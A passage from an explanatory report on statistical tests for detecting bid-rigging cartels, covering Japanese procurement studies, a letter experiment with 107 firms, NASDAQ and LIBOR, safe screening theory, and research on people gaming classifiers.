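The last row assumes that competing firms charge at least 2.5% above cost. Without some minimum, the firms might have failed to cut their bids simply because they were earning nothing. The researchers justify the minimum by the cost of preparing a bid, which earlier studies put at 2.2% to 3.9% of the engineer's estimate. A firm that spends this much on every bid and wins 22.6% of the time needs to earn roughly 10% to 17% of the estimate on each contract it wins to recover the expense, so a 2.5% minimum is modest.

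The 40% in the table is an upper limit on the share of competitive bids, so at least 60% were not competitive. This reduces the uncertainty that selective labels leave, because it gives a minimum level of misconduct without any investigation. But Tsuchiura is a favourable example. The researchers chose the city partly because it illustrates the method well, and they picked the sizes of the changes to give clear results.

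When all the municipal or all the national auctions are pooled, with fixed changes of 0.1% up and 2% down, testing only the higher bid detects very few non-competitive bids. Pooling mixes cartels with competing firms, whose narrow wins fill in the gap. Testing each firm separately detects more. Among the thirty most frequent bidders in each dataset, the upper limit on the share of competitive bids is below 100% for 18 of the municipal firms and 24 of the national ones. By chance, at most one or two competing firms in thirty should fail. The failures are mostly mild in the municipal data, where no firm's limit is below 86%, while the lowest in the national data is 71%.

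### Before and after the investigators came

The Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data during the period: installers of electric traffic signs, builders of the upper parts of bridges, suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, and builders of floodgates. Chassang and colleagues compared each group's bids before and after the Commission stepped in. The gap disappeared for three of the groups. It persisted for the concrete firms, which at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

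The upper limit on the share of competitive bids also rose after the investigation in each of the three industries with enough data. The bridge builders had too little, with only 58 bids afterwards. In the municipal auctions, the limit was lower for bids of at least 90% of the reserve price than for bids below that level, as one would expect if collusion raises prices.

In these checks the measure moves in the right direction, but the later bids, like the clean Swiss tenders, come from firms that knew the authority was watching. The explanation for why the gap stayed open among the concrete firms is plausible, but someone who expected it to close could have offered the same explanation for any industry where it didn't. None of the checks shows how often the test wrongly flags a market that has always been competitive, and the researchers rely on their proof for that.

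The proof's most important assumption is that a competing firm bids to maximize its profit from the current tender, regardless of the effect on its future. But firms do think ahead. One with a full order book may not want another job, and one that hopes to learn from a job may accept a loss. Chassang and colleagues argue that neither explains the data. A full order book acts like a higher cost, which makes a higher bid more attractive, so the gap remains unexplained. The hope of learning acts like a lower cost, in which case the firm should have cut its bid by 2% and won easily.

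Some more ordinary explanations for the gap also fail. If it came from firms rounding their bids, it should also appear between the second-lowest bid and the rest once the analyst removes the winner, and it does not. The chance to renegotiate later does not make the initial price unimportant, because the ministry pays for extra work in proportion to the original bid, so a higher bid also earns more for that work. Random mistakes would blur a gap. Persistent mistakes are harder to rule out, and a firm that is consistently wrong about its rivals can fail the test without colluding.

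### Narrow winners and narrow losers

When cartels share out work, the resulting patterns often look like those of honest competition. Under bid rotation, the winner tends to be a firm that has won little recently, but a competing firm with few jobs also bids low because it has idle crews. Other cartels let the current supplier keep each customer, but a current supplier may also win fairly because its depot is nearby or it knows the site. The Ticino cartel's rules on workload and distance had the same ambiguity.

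Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking only at near ties. A firm that does not know its rivals' exact bids cannot control whether it ends up just below the lowest of them or just above. Suppose firm A has low costs and wins 80% of its tenders against firm B. When A bids 950, there might be a 3.1% chance that B bids between 950 and 955, and a 3.0% chance that B bids between 945 and 950. In tenders that close, A wins 3.1 out of 6.1 times, or 51%. A's cost advantage lets it win more often by wider margins but has almost no effect on who wins near ties.

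If luck decides near ties, narrow winners should resemble narrow losers in everything settled before the auction, including their workload and whether they had held the contract before. The researchers fit one line through the winners' figures and another through the losers', and measure the jump between the lines where the margin is zero. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A cartel that picks winners by workload or past contracts will produce a jump, because its members arrange the narrow wins.

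The method detected a known cartel in the Ohio school milk market of the 1980s, where Hermstrüwer and Imhof's trained models had done worse than chance. Dairies around Cincinnati had agreed to leave each school district to its current supplier. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports how the area compared with the rest of the state. Outside Cincinnati, current suppliers won more often overall, but they made up about half of the narrow winners and a slightly smaller share of the narrow losers, a difference too small to reject competition. Around Cincinnati, they made up roughly 80% of the narrow winners and 20% of the narrow losers.

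Unlike the rebid and missing-bids checks, the comparison includes a market where the test should find nothing. The case was easy in one respect, because the researchers already knew how the dairies allocated contracts and could test for that rule.

The researchers had data on roughly 11,000 municipal auctions held in Japan's Tohoku region between 2004 and 2018. No firm in them had faced charges, and the researchers did not know what rule the firms might have used to allocate contracts. For recurring contracts, such as maintenance work, about a quarter of narrow winners had held the contract before, compared with about a tenth of narrow losers. Recurring contracts made up less than 5% of the auctions. For the rest, the researchers counted the projects each firm had won in the previous 90 days and compared the count with the firm's own average. By this measure, narrow winners had less recent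 work than narrow losers, as would be expected if firms were taking turns.

That second jump is around a tenth of a standard deviation. A jump that small could come from a few auctions with strict rotation or many with loose rotation. It does not show which near ties the firms had arranged, or which firms took part.

*A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, applies the method to Indonesia, Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and the state of California. In Indonesia, firms that won narrowly had significantly less work on their books than firms that lost narrowly. The researchers estimate that at least about 3% of the Indonesian auctions were non-competitive, and at least about 5% of those run through electronic procurement. As in Tsuchiura, these minimums do not count cartels that allocate contracts by some other rule.

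### Cartels that pass

Each test misses some collusion that the others may catch. The close-bids test would have found few near ties in the Ticino cartel's bids, because the members kept the designated winner about 5% below the cover bids. The missing-bids test should have flagged the cartel, since a firm that is 5% below its nearest rival can raise its bid by 1% without losing any contracts. Nobody appears to have tried that test on the Ticino data.

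A cartel could close the gap by placing some cover bids just above the winner's. But this would create near ties, and there might be a jump in workload or past contracts between the narrow winners and narrow losers. The cover bidders would also look odd, because a firm that keeps losing narrowly could win many more contracts by bidding slightly less. Chassang and colleagues suggest that the gap may itself result from cartels avoiding near ties, which authorities had treated as suspicious.

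However, a cartel that drew lots for each contract would pass the close-bids test, because its winners would have nothing in common to detect. The rebid test cannot be applied to the 80% of auctions that ended in the first round, and it has little to compare if the cover bidders stay well above the designated winner from the start. All three tests need losing bids, so they cannot be used if the members divide up the territory and only one of them bids in each part. Firms that bid rarely will also tend to pass, because there is too little data to reject competition.

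A cartel whose members all multiply their competitive bids by 1.45 would pass Bajari and Ye's tests in theory. It would also pass these tests if the firms did the same in every round and the reserve price had gradually risen with the bids. Its records would be identical to those of competing firms whose costs are 45% higher, so only independent information about costs could tell the two apart. Such a cartel would be hard to run, though, because any member could win more work by bidding slightly less. To prevent this, the others would need a strong threat, such as the Ticino firms' control over asphalt.

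### Non-competitive is not the same as illegal

If the assumptions hold, a firm that fails one of these tests has not been bidding in its own short-term interest. A court wants to know whether the firm agreed with others to bid that way. Two road builders might each learn over the years that undercutting the other starts a price war, and so stay out of each other's towns without speaking. The test would correctly reject their bids as uncompetitive. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is not a conspiracy to fix prices, which US law punishes.

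The rebid evidence comes closest to showing an agreement. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that the firms must have communicated, because projects differ so much in size and specification that rivals have no obvious price to settle on without talking. To lose the second round repeatedly by a fraction of a per cent, a firm needs to know what the winner will bid. This is a strong inference about the auctions as a whole, but it does not show who spoke to whom about a particular project, which a prosecutor would have to prove.

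In the United States, suspicious bids alone are often not enough to start a case. Chassang and Kawai point to the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which changed the burden of proof a plaintiff must meet before discovery, the stage at which it can demand the other side's documents. A plaintiff therefore cannot get the documents that would prove an agreement until it has some other evidence of one. US prosecutors instead get most of their usable evidence from leniency applicants. In See-Gaster, by contrast, the Swiss Commission could open an investigation based on a screen.

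Chassang and Kawai suggest that buyers can change the auction when they suspect collusion but cannot prove it. In Japanese municipal auctions that had probably been rigged, setting a minimum price brought lower bids and more bidders. A minimum price limits how far a cartel can punish a member who breaks the agreement, since a price war cannot go below it. Prices also fell when the national ministry began scoring the quality of proposals as well as their price, because a cartel cannot be sure that its designated winner will get the best score.

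In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) tried another option, telling some of the Japanese firms what their bids look like.

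## Letters to 107 Japanese firms: what suspects did when told of the test

On 12 February 2019, Kawai and Nakabayashi posted letters to 107 Japanese construction firms. In each letter they explained a statistical test for bid rigging and showed the firm that its own bids had failed it. They sent nothing to another 133 firms whose bids had also failed, and then compared how the two groups bid. They chose the recipients at random, so other changes in the industry should have affected both groups alike. Comparing a single cartel before and after its discovery doesn't control for such changes.

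### Near ties when quality counts

The firms bid for work from the same ministry as those in the rebid study, but under newer rules. Since about 2006 the ministry has awarded almost all its contracts, some 9,000 a year worth about $17 billion, on a combination of price and quality. Each firm submits a price and a technical proposal, officials mark the proposal, and

score = quality mark / price

The lowest mark is 100, and the highest runs from about 130 for simple jobs to 190 for complicated ones. The bid with the highest score wins, as long as its price does not exceed a secret reserve price.

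Kawai and Nakabayashi adapted their close-bids method, which assumes that luck decides near ties between competing firms. For what may be called the price-gap test, they took losers whose scores were very close to the winner's and measured how much higher their prices were than the winner's. For the score-gap test, they took firms that had bid just above the lowest price and measured how much lower their scores were than the lowest bidder's. Among competing firms, both gaps should average zero.

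Suppose the reserve price is 100, in millions of yen, and a cartel gives the contract to a firm with a mark of 150, which bids 95 and scores 1.579. Another member has a better proposal, with a mark of 156, and would win at any price below 98.8. Its bid of 99 scores 1.576, so it loses by 0.2% with a price 4.2% above the winner's. If the two firms were competing, the higher-priced firm would win about half of such near ties, and over many auctions the average price gap between narrow winners and narrow losers would disappear.

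If the cartel chooses the better firm, which bids 95 and scores 1.642, the other firm could bid as low as 91.4 and still lose. According to Kawai and Nakabayashi, many firms in this position bid slightly above the designated winner, perhaps out of caution. A bid of 95.5 is 0.5% higher than the winner's, and its score is 4.3% lower, partly because of the higher price.

Japan's competition authority prosecuted the paving company Nippo for rigging contracts let by NEXCO-East, which runs highways in eastern Japan. It did not prosecute Nippo over the ministry's contracts, but press reports suggested that the paving firms may have colluded on those too. In the ministry auctions that Nippo entered, the price gap fell from 3.7% in fiscal year 2012 to 0.2% over the following three years. The score gap fell from 4.2% to 1.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the 2012 figures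 come from only 73 observations, and the later score gap is so imprecise that the true value could still be 4%.

### From 4,000 firms to 13 pairs of groups

Kawai and Nakabayashi ran both tests on a little over 4,000 firms that had bid in at least five of the ministry's auctions between April 2015 and March 2017. At the 5% level, 635 failed the price-gap test and 601 failed the score-gap test. In all, 1,143 firms failed at least one test, and 93 of them failed both.

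Many of these firms could have been honest, since about 390 of the 4,000 would have failed one test or the other by chance even if all had been competing. That is a third of the number that did fail. The researchers therefore looked at a plot of each firm's bids and kept only the 240 firms with a clearly visible gap. They calculate that if they had instead taken the 240 most extreme test results, about 2% would have been competing firms, and they argue that inspecting the plots should do at least as well. That is plausible but untested on these firms. The 2% also excludes firms that avoid undercutting one another without any agreement, because the tests rightly treat them as not competing.

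The 240 firms were mostly small, averaging about 27 engineers and around $20 million in annual sales. Firms that bid against each other were likely to talk, so if one received a letter, the others might hear of it. The researchers therefore sorted the firms into 26 groups whose members often bid against each other and rarely against firms in other groups. They matched the groups into 13 pairs by location, type of work and size, and drew one group from each pair at random to receive letters. They accepted only draws in which the firms that would get letters and those that would not were similar in their winning bids, test results and number of auctions.

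Academics sent the letters, with no publicity and no threat of prosecution. In each letter, they explained Nippo's graphs from before and after the investigation, set the firm's own graphs beside them, and listed the auctions they had used. They also asked whether the firm knew of such screens and thought they could help it obey competition law. Thirty-four firms replied.

### What changed after the letters

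The table gives the gaps for firms that had failed the test in question. The "before" period runs from April 2015 to mid-February 2019, and the "after" period starts in mid-March 2019.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap, firms that received letters | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Price gap, firms that did not | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Score gap, firms that received letters | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Score gap, firms that did not | 2.4% | 1.5% |

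The gaps shrank even among firms that received no letter. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen firms with unusually large gaps, some of which were large by chance. Without the comparison firms, the whole fall from 2.0% to 0.3% would have looked like an effect of the letters.

To test whether chance could explain the extra fall, Kawai and Nakabayashi compared the actual draw with the other ways it could have come out. Thirteen pairs allow 8,192 allocations, of which 704 met their conditions for balance. For each of the 704, they calculated the difference between the two sides as if the letters had been sent that way. If the letters had no effect, the true allocation should look like any other. For the price gap, it ranked at the 4.8th percentile, so fewer than one allocation in twenty showed as large an extra fall. For the score gap, about 28% of allocations showed a larger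 change, so that result could easily be chance. On the two tests together, 6.4% of allocations were more extreme.

This is moderate evidence. The 4.8% counts only changes in the expected direction. Counting equally large changes in either direction would double it to about 10%, because swapping the two groups in every pair gives the same difference with the opposite sign. The one-sided figure is defensible, since a letter should shrink the gap whether the firm stops colluding or hides the collusion.

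The result was also stronger in a January 2023 draft, in which Kawai and Nakabayashi reported that the change in the price-gap test was significant at the 1% level. That draft measured the change in each group's t-statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error. A t-statistic can fall because a group bid in fewer auctions, even if its gap stays the same. The later version measures the gap itself, so its weaker result is more reliable.

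### Hiding collusion or stopping it

Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price and losing bids at about 97%, whether or not firms had received a letter. If the firms had started to compete, their prices should have fallen, as prices in Ticino did when the cartel there collapsed.

In auctions with firms that had received letters, losers did become substantially more likely to bid above the reserve price, which made their bids invalid. The increase was larger than in 96% of the possible allocations of the letters. The losers' average quality mark also fell, but largely because the ministry records a mark of 100, or none at all, for an invalid bid.

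The example shows why a cartel might respond this way. Its members want the firm with a mark of 150 to win at 95. The better firm's bid of 99 produces a near tie in score at a much higher price, which the price-gap test is designed to detect. Raising that bid to the reserve price of 100 would leave the firm only 1.2% behind in score, with a price 5.3% above the winner's. If it bids 101, the ministry records a mark of 100 and its score falls 37% behind, so the test excludes the auction because it no longer contains a near tie. The cartel could also have opened up a 3% gap in score by cutting the winning price to about 92.3, but that would have cost it 2.7 million yen. Because the reserve price is secret, some losers may have exceeded it unintentionally when they bid higher to stay well behind the winner.

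Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms kept colluding and hid the evidence. An authority that had sent the letters and then used the price-gap test to check the results would have concluded that the firms had stopped colluding.

### How far the conclusion holds

The researchers picked the firms because of their bids, and no court had found that they rigged these auctions. An honest firm alarmed by the letter might also have bid higher on jobs it did not much want, and some of those bids would have been invalid. But this could explain the results only if many of the 107 firms were honest, which is unlikely if the researchers' model of competition is right.

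It is harder to rule out that a few groups stopped colluding while the rest hid it or did nothing. If two of the 13 groups had stopped and their winning bids had dropped by 10% of the reserve price, the average across the groups would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the letters did not restore competition generally, but it cannot show what each group did.

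The 2023 draft contains a more direct check. As in the Tohoku auctions, Kawai and Nakabayashi compared how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won. Among the firms that received letters, narrow winners had less recent work both before and after the letters, which suggests that the firms were still taking turns. Kawai and Nakabayashi found this difference when they counted work won over the previous 45, 60 or 90 days, but they do not report one for 30, 120 or 150 days. The main text of the 2024 version omits the check, so the check adds only a little support.

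The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of labelling bids made after an investigation as clean, as Fazekas and colleagues did for the 73 European cartels. The firms that received letters closed their price gaps without lowering their prices, so Nippo may not have returned to competition when its gap closed after 2012. A clean label is safer where prices also fell, as they did in Ticino.

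### The trace left by adapting

By bidding above the reserve price, the designated losers in effect withdrew from the auction. Competition authorities already treat it as a warning sign when qualified firms decline to bid, so the cartels may have passed one screen but become easier to detect with another. Kawai and Nakabayashi take this as support for using several screens at once, because whatever a cartel does to pass one may be costly or make it fail another.

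The experiment supports only part of that argument. It shows that adapting left a trace that an authority could have found by counting valid bids. But the cartels seem to have lost no money by adapting, since winning bids did not fall. An authority would also need to know how often honest firms bid above a secret reserve price before treating invalid bids as suspicious. And the researchers told the firms about near ties but not about invalid bids, so a cartel that knew of both screens might have found a way to avoid them.

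In the 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that regulators should be cautious about giving firms detailed evidence that the firms can easily conceal. This is one reason to keep screens secret, as many authorities do. Economists have since worked out what an authority can still achieve with a test that every cartel knows.

### When the exposure was public

Earlier cases of exposure had seemed more encouraging. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted American share prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer on the NASDAQ stock market earned the spread, the difference between its buying and selling prices for a share. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞) for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. If both prices are in even eighths, the spread cannot be less than 25 cents.

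Newspapers reported on 26 and 27 May 1994 that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. The dealers could have passed the test without narrowing their spreads, for example by buying at 20⅛ and selling at 20⅜, which are odd eighths 25 cents apart.

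The effect may have been limited to a few famous companies. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, cites four studies that found no such reaction in the other shares that Christie and Schultz had flagged or in a larger sample of 300. He doubts that the dealers managed to widen spreads at all, and argues that spreads were wide because dealers risked trading with better-informed customers. The association that ran NASDAQ had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original finding, and a leading finance journal rejected his paper. But he accepts that some dealers tried to fix prices, since federal investigators obtained recordings of traders berating others for "breaking the spread". The dealers settled a class action for $925 million.

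The second case is LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used to set payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each morning a panel of banks reported the rate at which they thought they could borrow. The organisers dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. During the financial crisis, a bank that reported a high rate risked looking desperate for cash, so some banks reported rates that were too low.

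On 16 April 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported bankers' doubts about Libor, and the British Bankers' Association, which oversaw the rate, said it had brought forward a review. The next day three-month dollar Libor rose by 0.08 percentage points, its largest jump since the previous August (Mollenkamp 2008, *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too*). Analysts thought the rate was 0.3 to 0.4 points too low, so the rise closed at most about a quarter of the gap.

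The rest of the correction took much longer. Monticini and Thornton (2013), in *The Effect of Underreporting on LIBOR Rates*, compared LIBOR with the rates banks paid on large certificates of deposit, which carry a similar risk. By 2007, LIBOR had slipped by about 0.055 points relative to those rates. The three-month rate recovered only in December 2008 and the one-month rate in March 2009, six and nine months after the newspaper published a fuller analysis in May 2008. Kawai and Nakabayashi cite this study as evidence that banks stopped underreporting after press reports. The dates fit official pressure better, because the three-month rate recovered about two weeks after the bankers' association published draft rules requiring banks to audit their submissions. Both explanations are uncertain because of the turmoil in lending markets that autumn.

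Regulators' findings also suggest that misconduct ends slowly. A notice from the Financial Services Authority (2012), Britain's financial regulator at the time, describes improper submissions that Barclays made from September 2007 to May 2009 to avoid bad press. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, found that UBS first told its staff to "err on the low side" and later to aim for "the middle of the pack". Its misconduct, which also included rigging rates to profit from trades, continued after it learned of the investigation in October 2008. The stated motive for the change was to protect the bank's reputation, but a false rate in the middle of the panel's submissions would also pass any check for outliers.

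Kawai and Nakabayashi suggest that the firms that received letters behaved differently from the dealers and banks because nobody had exposed them publicly and no regulator was about to act. This is plausible for NASDAQ, although customers could also watch dealers' quotes far more easily than a small builder's bids. The experiment cannot test this explanation, because no letter came with publicity or a threat. A summary of the project in KAKEN (2020), Japan's database of publicly funded research, concludes that firms that break the law as organisations can hardly be expected to correct themselves, and that strict punishment is necessary. The letters support the first half, but they did not test punishment.

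By September 2026 Kawai and Nakabayashi had not published the experiment in a journal, and nobody appears to have repeated it. A related trial approaches the buyers instead of the suspects. In *How Municipalities Respond to Evidence of Bid-Rigging*, Kawai, Kono and Nakabayashi (2024) registered a plan to send evidence of bidding rings to the governments and legislatures of 28 Japanese municipalities, and to compare them with 27 others. They planned to track bids, the number and identity of bidders, the auction format and the minutes of the legislatures until March 2026. They have not yet posted results.

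## Safe tests: screening cartels that know the method

The Japanese firms that received letters faced no penalty if they failed the test again. When an authority announces a test and investigates whoever fails it, cartels have a much stronger reason to adapt, and the test may even help them. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) begins with a test that makes a cartel possible where none could have survived before.

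### A test that strengthens a cartel

Suppose three firms bid in a long series of tenders with a reserve price of 1. For simplicity, the work costs them nothing. Their discount factor is 0.6, so each firm values income from the next tender at 60% of the same income today, income from the one after at 36%, and so on. The firms would like to bid 1 every time and let the buyer draw lots, so that each earns 0.33 per tender on average.

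Any of the three firms could bid slightly less than 1 and take the whole contract. The others would then stop colluding, and competition would drive the price to zero. The cheat would earn about 1 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.6, that is worth the same as 0.4 in every tender, since 0.4 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 1. Colluding would earn each firm only 0.33 per tender, so every firm would cheat, and the cartel cannot form. In general, n firms in this position cannot collude if their discount factor is below (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three firms.

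Now suppose the authority announces that after the fifth tender it will look for a sudden change of more than 0.1 in the winning bid. This is a common way to screen for cartels, because a jump may mark the start or the end of one. If the authority finds one, it investigates all three firms, which costs each firm an expected 2, or twice the price of a contract. If a firm now undercuts the others in the first tender, it starts a price war, the winning bid falls from 1 to 0, and the authority investigates.

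| Value to each firm, per tender | Share the contracts | Undercut in the first tender |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Test after the fifth tender | 0.306 | 0.296 |

Sharing is worth a little less than before because the cartel ends once the test is over, but the penalty makes cheating worth less than sharing, so the firms keep colluding. Cheating in a later tender is even less attractive because the penalty comes sooner. In the fifth tender, the firms have no future profits to protect, and one might be tempted to undercut the others by too little to trigger the test. To prevent this, they all bid 0.9, the lowest price that passes, so that any lower bid triggers an investigation.

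Harrington (2004) identified this danger before Ortner and colleagues did. *Cartel Pricing Dynamics in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* showed that antitrust laws can make a cartel more stable and so allow it to charge more.

### What makes a test safe

The test for jumps helps the cartel because a firm that leaves the cartel and competes will fail it. Ortner and colleagues therefore propose tests that a competing firm passes whatever the other firms do. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable one for that tender alone, given how the others bid. Let M be the number of tenders that the authority monitors. A test is asymptotically safe if

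P(firm passes) ≥ 1 − G(M), where G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows

for every firm that bids competitively throughout the monitored tenders. This must hold in every environment the authority thinks possible, meaning every combination of firms' costs, what they know about each other, and what they spend on preparing a bid. It must also hold when the other firms are colluding. An earlier version by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2019) required competitive firms to pass with probability one, which is more than a test on a limited number of tenders can usually guarantee.

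The main result is that safe tests create no substantial new scope for collusion. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cartel member can leave at any time and bid competitively from then on. It will not lose money on average, because it can always decline to bid.
2. If it does this during the monitored tenders, it passes a safe test with probability of at least 1 − G(M), even if the remaining members try to make it fail.
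3. Its expected penalty is therefore at most G(M) times the fine, which becomes negligible with enough data as long as the fine does not grow faster than G(M) shrinks.
4. So the test barely worsens the harshest punishment that a cartel can inflict on a member who cheats.
5. A cartel holds together only if its members prefer sharing to cheating and being punished. The test adds almost nothing to the punishment, and it cannot make sharing more profitable, so any agreement that survives with the test could have survived, at least approximately, without it.

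In the example with three firms, a safe test that wrongly fails 1% of competitive firms would reduce the value of undercutting only from 0.4 to 0.399, which is still more than 0.333, so the cartel cannot form. Honest industries also lose little, because a competitive firm's expected loss is again at most G(M) times the fine.

The second premise depends on how the model defines competition. A firm that accepts a loss on one job to win later ones does not count as competitive, so the test could flag it even if it isn't colluding. The model assumes that a firm's costs do not depend on how much work it has already won, but real builders' costs rise as their order books fill. The model also uses a single test date, although the main results hold for a random date too.

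### Which familiar screens are safe

Ortner and colleagues judge several known tests by this standard. The table gives their verdicts.

| Test | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in the winning price | No | A competing firm sees the same jump if a cartel around it starts a price war |
| Do firms respond to costs in the same way? (Bajari and Ye) | No | Two cartel members can bid so differently that no third firm could match both |
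| Are firms' unexplained bids unrelated? (Bajari and Ye) | Yes, if firms' costs are independent | A firm that competes does not know what the others will bid |
| Do firms win when they have little recent work? | No | A cartel can time its low bids to make an outsider's wins follow this pattern |
| The same question, asked only about near ties | Yes | Competing firms cannot control who wins a near tie |
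| Do losing bids ignore costs? | No, but harmless | A firm that leaves the cartel can always choose bids that follow its costs |
| Coefficient of variation and relative distance | Probably not | They flag a whole tender, including any honest firm that took part |

A test can be unsafe without strengthening a cartel, as the row on losing bids shows. Authorities can still use unsafe screens safely if they investigate only the firms that also fail a safe test. In See-Gaster, the Commission could have used the coefficient of variation to find suspicious tenders quickly, then checked each firm's bids with a safe test. Investigating firms that fail any one of several safe tests is also safe, so an authority can keep adding safe tests as it learns how cartels behave.

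### Too many near ties, and too few

A safe test can do more than avoid harm. Suppose preparing a bid costs a firm k. Let c be the cost of the work, b the bid, and D(b) the chance of winning with it. A competing firm bids only if D(b) · (b − c) is at least k. Its margin, b − c, must therefore be at least k too, as its chance of winning cannot exceed 1. Nor can it gain by cutting its bid by a small amount d:

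D(b − d) · (b − d − c) ≤ D(b) · (b − c)

Rearranging, and using the fact that the margin is at least k, gives

D(b − d) − D(b) ≤ d / k

If preparing a bid costs 3% of the reserve price, a competing firm should lose by less than 0.5% in at most one tender in six. If an authority fails only firms that lose this narrowly in more than 40% of their tenders, then in the model it would wrongly fail a competing firm at most 6.6% of the time after 100 tenders and at most 0.4% of the time after 200. The true rates are probably lower.

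This test can break a cartel. Suppose two firms have no costs except 3 for preparing each bid, the reserve price is 100, and the buyer cancels any tender with a single bidder. Without the test, the cartel does best if both firms bid 100 every time and earn 47 each on average. But every tender is then a tie, so both fail the test. To pass, the loser must usually bid well above the winner. It cannot bid above 100, so the winning price has to fall. Lower profits in later tenders give the firms less reason to protect the cartel now. This lowers the price they can trust each other to bid, and profits fall further. Ortner and colleagues prove that for some discount factors the cartel collapses completely.

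With realistic figures, however, these discount factors lie in a very narrow range. For the test to be safe, d must be less than the permitted share of narrow losses multiplied by the preparation cost. With two firms, the test can therefore lower the average price by at most an eighth of the preparation cost, or 0.375 here. The cartel needs a discount factor of at least 0.51546 without the test and about 0.51552 with it. The example thus proves that a safe test can break up a cartel, but this cartel was already close to collapse. The model also excludes what seems to have happened after the letters in Japan, when more losing firms bid above the reserve price, which opens a gap between the bids without lowering the winning price.

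A cartel that expects the authority to look for near ties can survive by telling its members to avoid them. Very few losing bids would then fall just above the winner's, and few winning bids would fall just below the reserve price. Ortner and colleagues find both patterns in about 400 auctions held in Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009, with a median of five bidders and a median winning bid of about $98,000. They suggest that the missing bids found across Japanese procurement may be a response to screens for bids that are too close together. If so, cartels that avoid near ties to pass those screens fail the missing-bids test described earlier, which is also safe.

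Ortner and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2021 draft that cartels' responses to such tests "explain" the Japanese patterns. By 2022 they called the evidence "suggestive", which is fairer. They do not compare bids from before and after an authority began checking for near ties, and a gap can have other causes. It can come from a mediator who helps the cartel coordinate its bids, as they note, or from the need to make sure that the designated winner wins. The Ticino firms left a gap for this second reason years before the Swiss Commission started to develop its screens. The letters remain the best evidence that cartels adapt to this kind of test. Ortner and colleagues also cite studies finding that companies tend to keep mergers just below the size that brings regulatory scrutiny.

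### People who game a classifier

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem with loan applicants, students and spammers, but their work depends much more on how hard it is to fake the data.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant may then change their data at a cost that both players know. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data. In one example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well and begins to admit pupils on that basis, so parents buy books they will never read.

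Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy books to get a place only if they need fewer than 50. If the school sets the requirement at 149, a home with 100 books will buy 49 and qualify, while a home with 99 would need 50 and will not buy them. The school admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but honest families also have to buy useless books. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding such a rule when the cost of faking depends, as here, only on the difference in value between the starting point and the end point. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that fast algorithms probably cannot find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change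 improves.

The method fails when a cartel can make its bids look honest at no cost. The cartel in the invented tender for a town's road, for instance, could do so by spreading out its cover bids. If every cartel can do this, rigged tenders will also pass any threshold that honest ones pass.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study any prediction that changes what it predicts, without modelling the cost of faking. They ask what happens if the analyst keeps retraining the model on the data that result, and call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model again. In their simplest example, a feature has a true effect of 0.2 on an outcome, and acting on the model's forecasts adds a fifth of whatever effect the model assumes. A first model estimates 0.2, which raises the actual effect to 0.24. Retraining raises it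 to 0.248, and it eventually settles at 0.25. This stable model is not the best one. The model with the smallest error would assume 0.33, because strong forecasts push the outcome in the predicted direction and make it easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the analyst's measure of error meets certain conditions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies this smoothness assumption as the main difference between their approach and models that start with what people want. The assumption is doubtful for cartels, because a slightly stricter test could lead many designated losers to start bidding above the reserve price all at once.

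Retraining also takes time. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, reports a simulation in which people fake their data after each new rule. The average squared error was 3,961 at first, 626 after one round of retraining, 4.4 after three, and 2.1 after a hundred. Getting close to the best achievable figure, 1.9, took more than a thousand rounds, and the rules never settled if the analyst used only the latest data. The researchers chose the simulation to show how standard methods can fail. Most of the improvement came early, but Swiss bid-rigging investigations normally take about three years, so even three rounds of new verdicts would take most of a decade.

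### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

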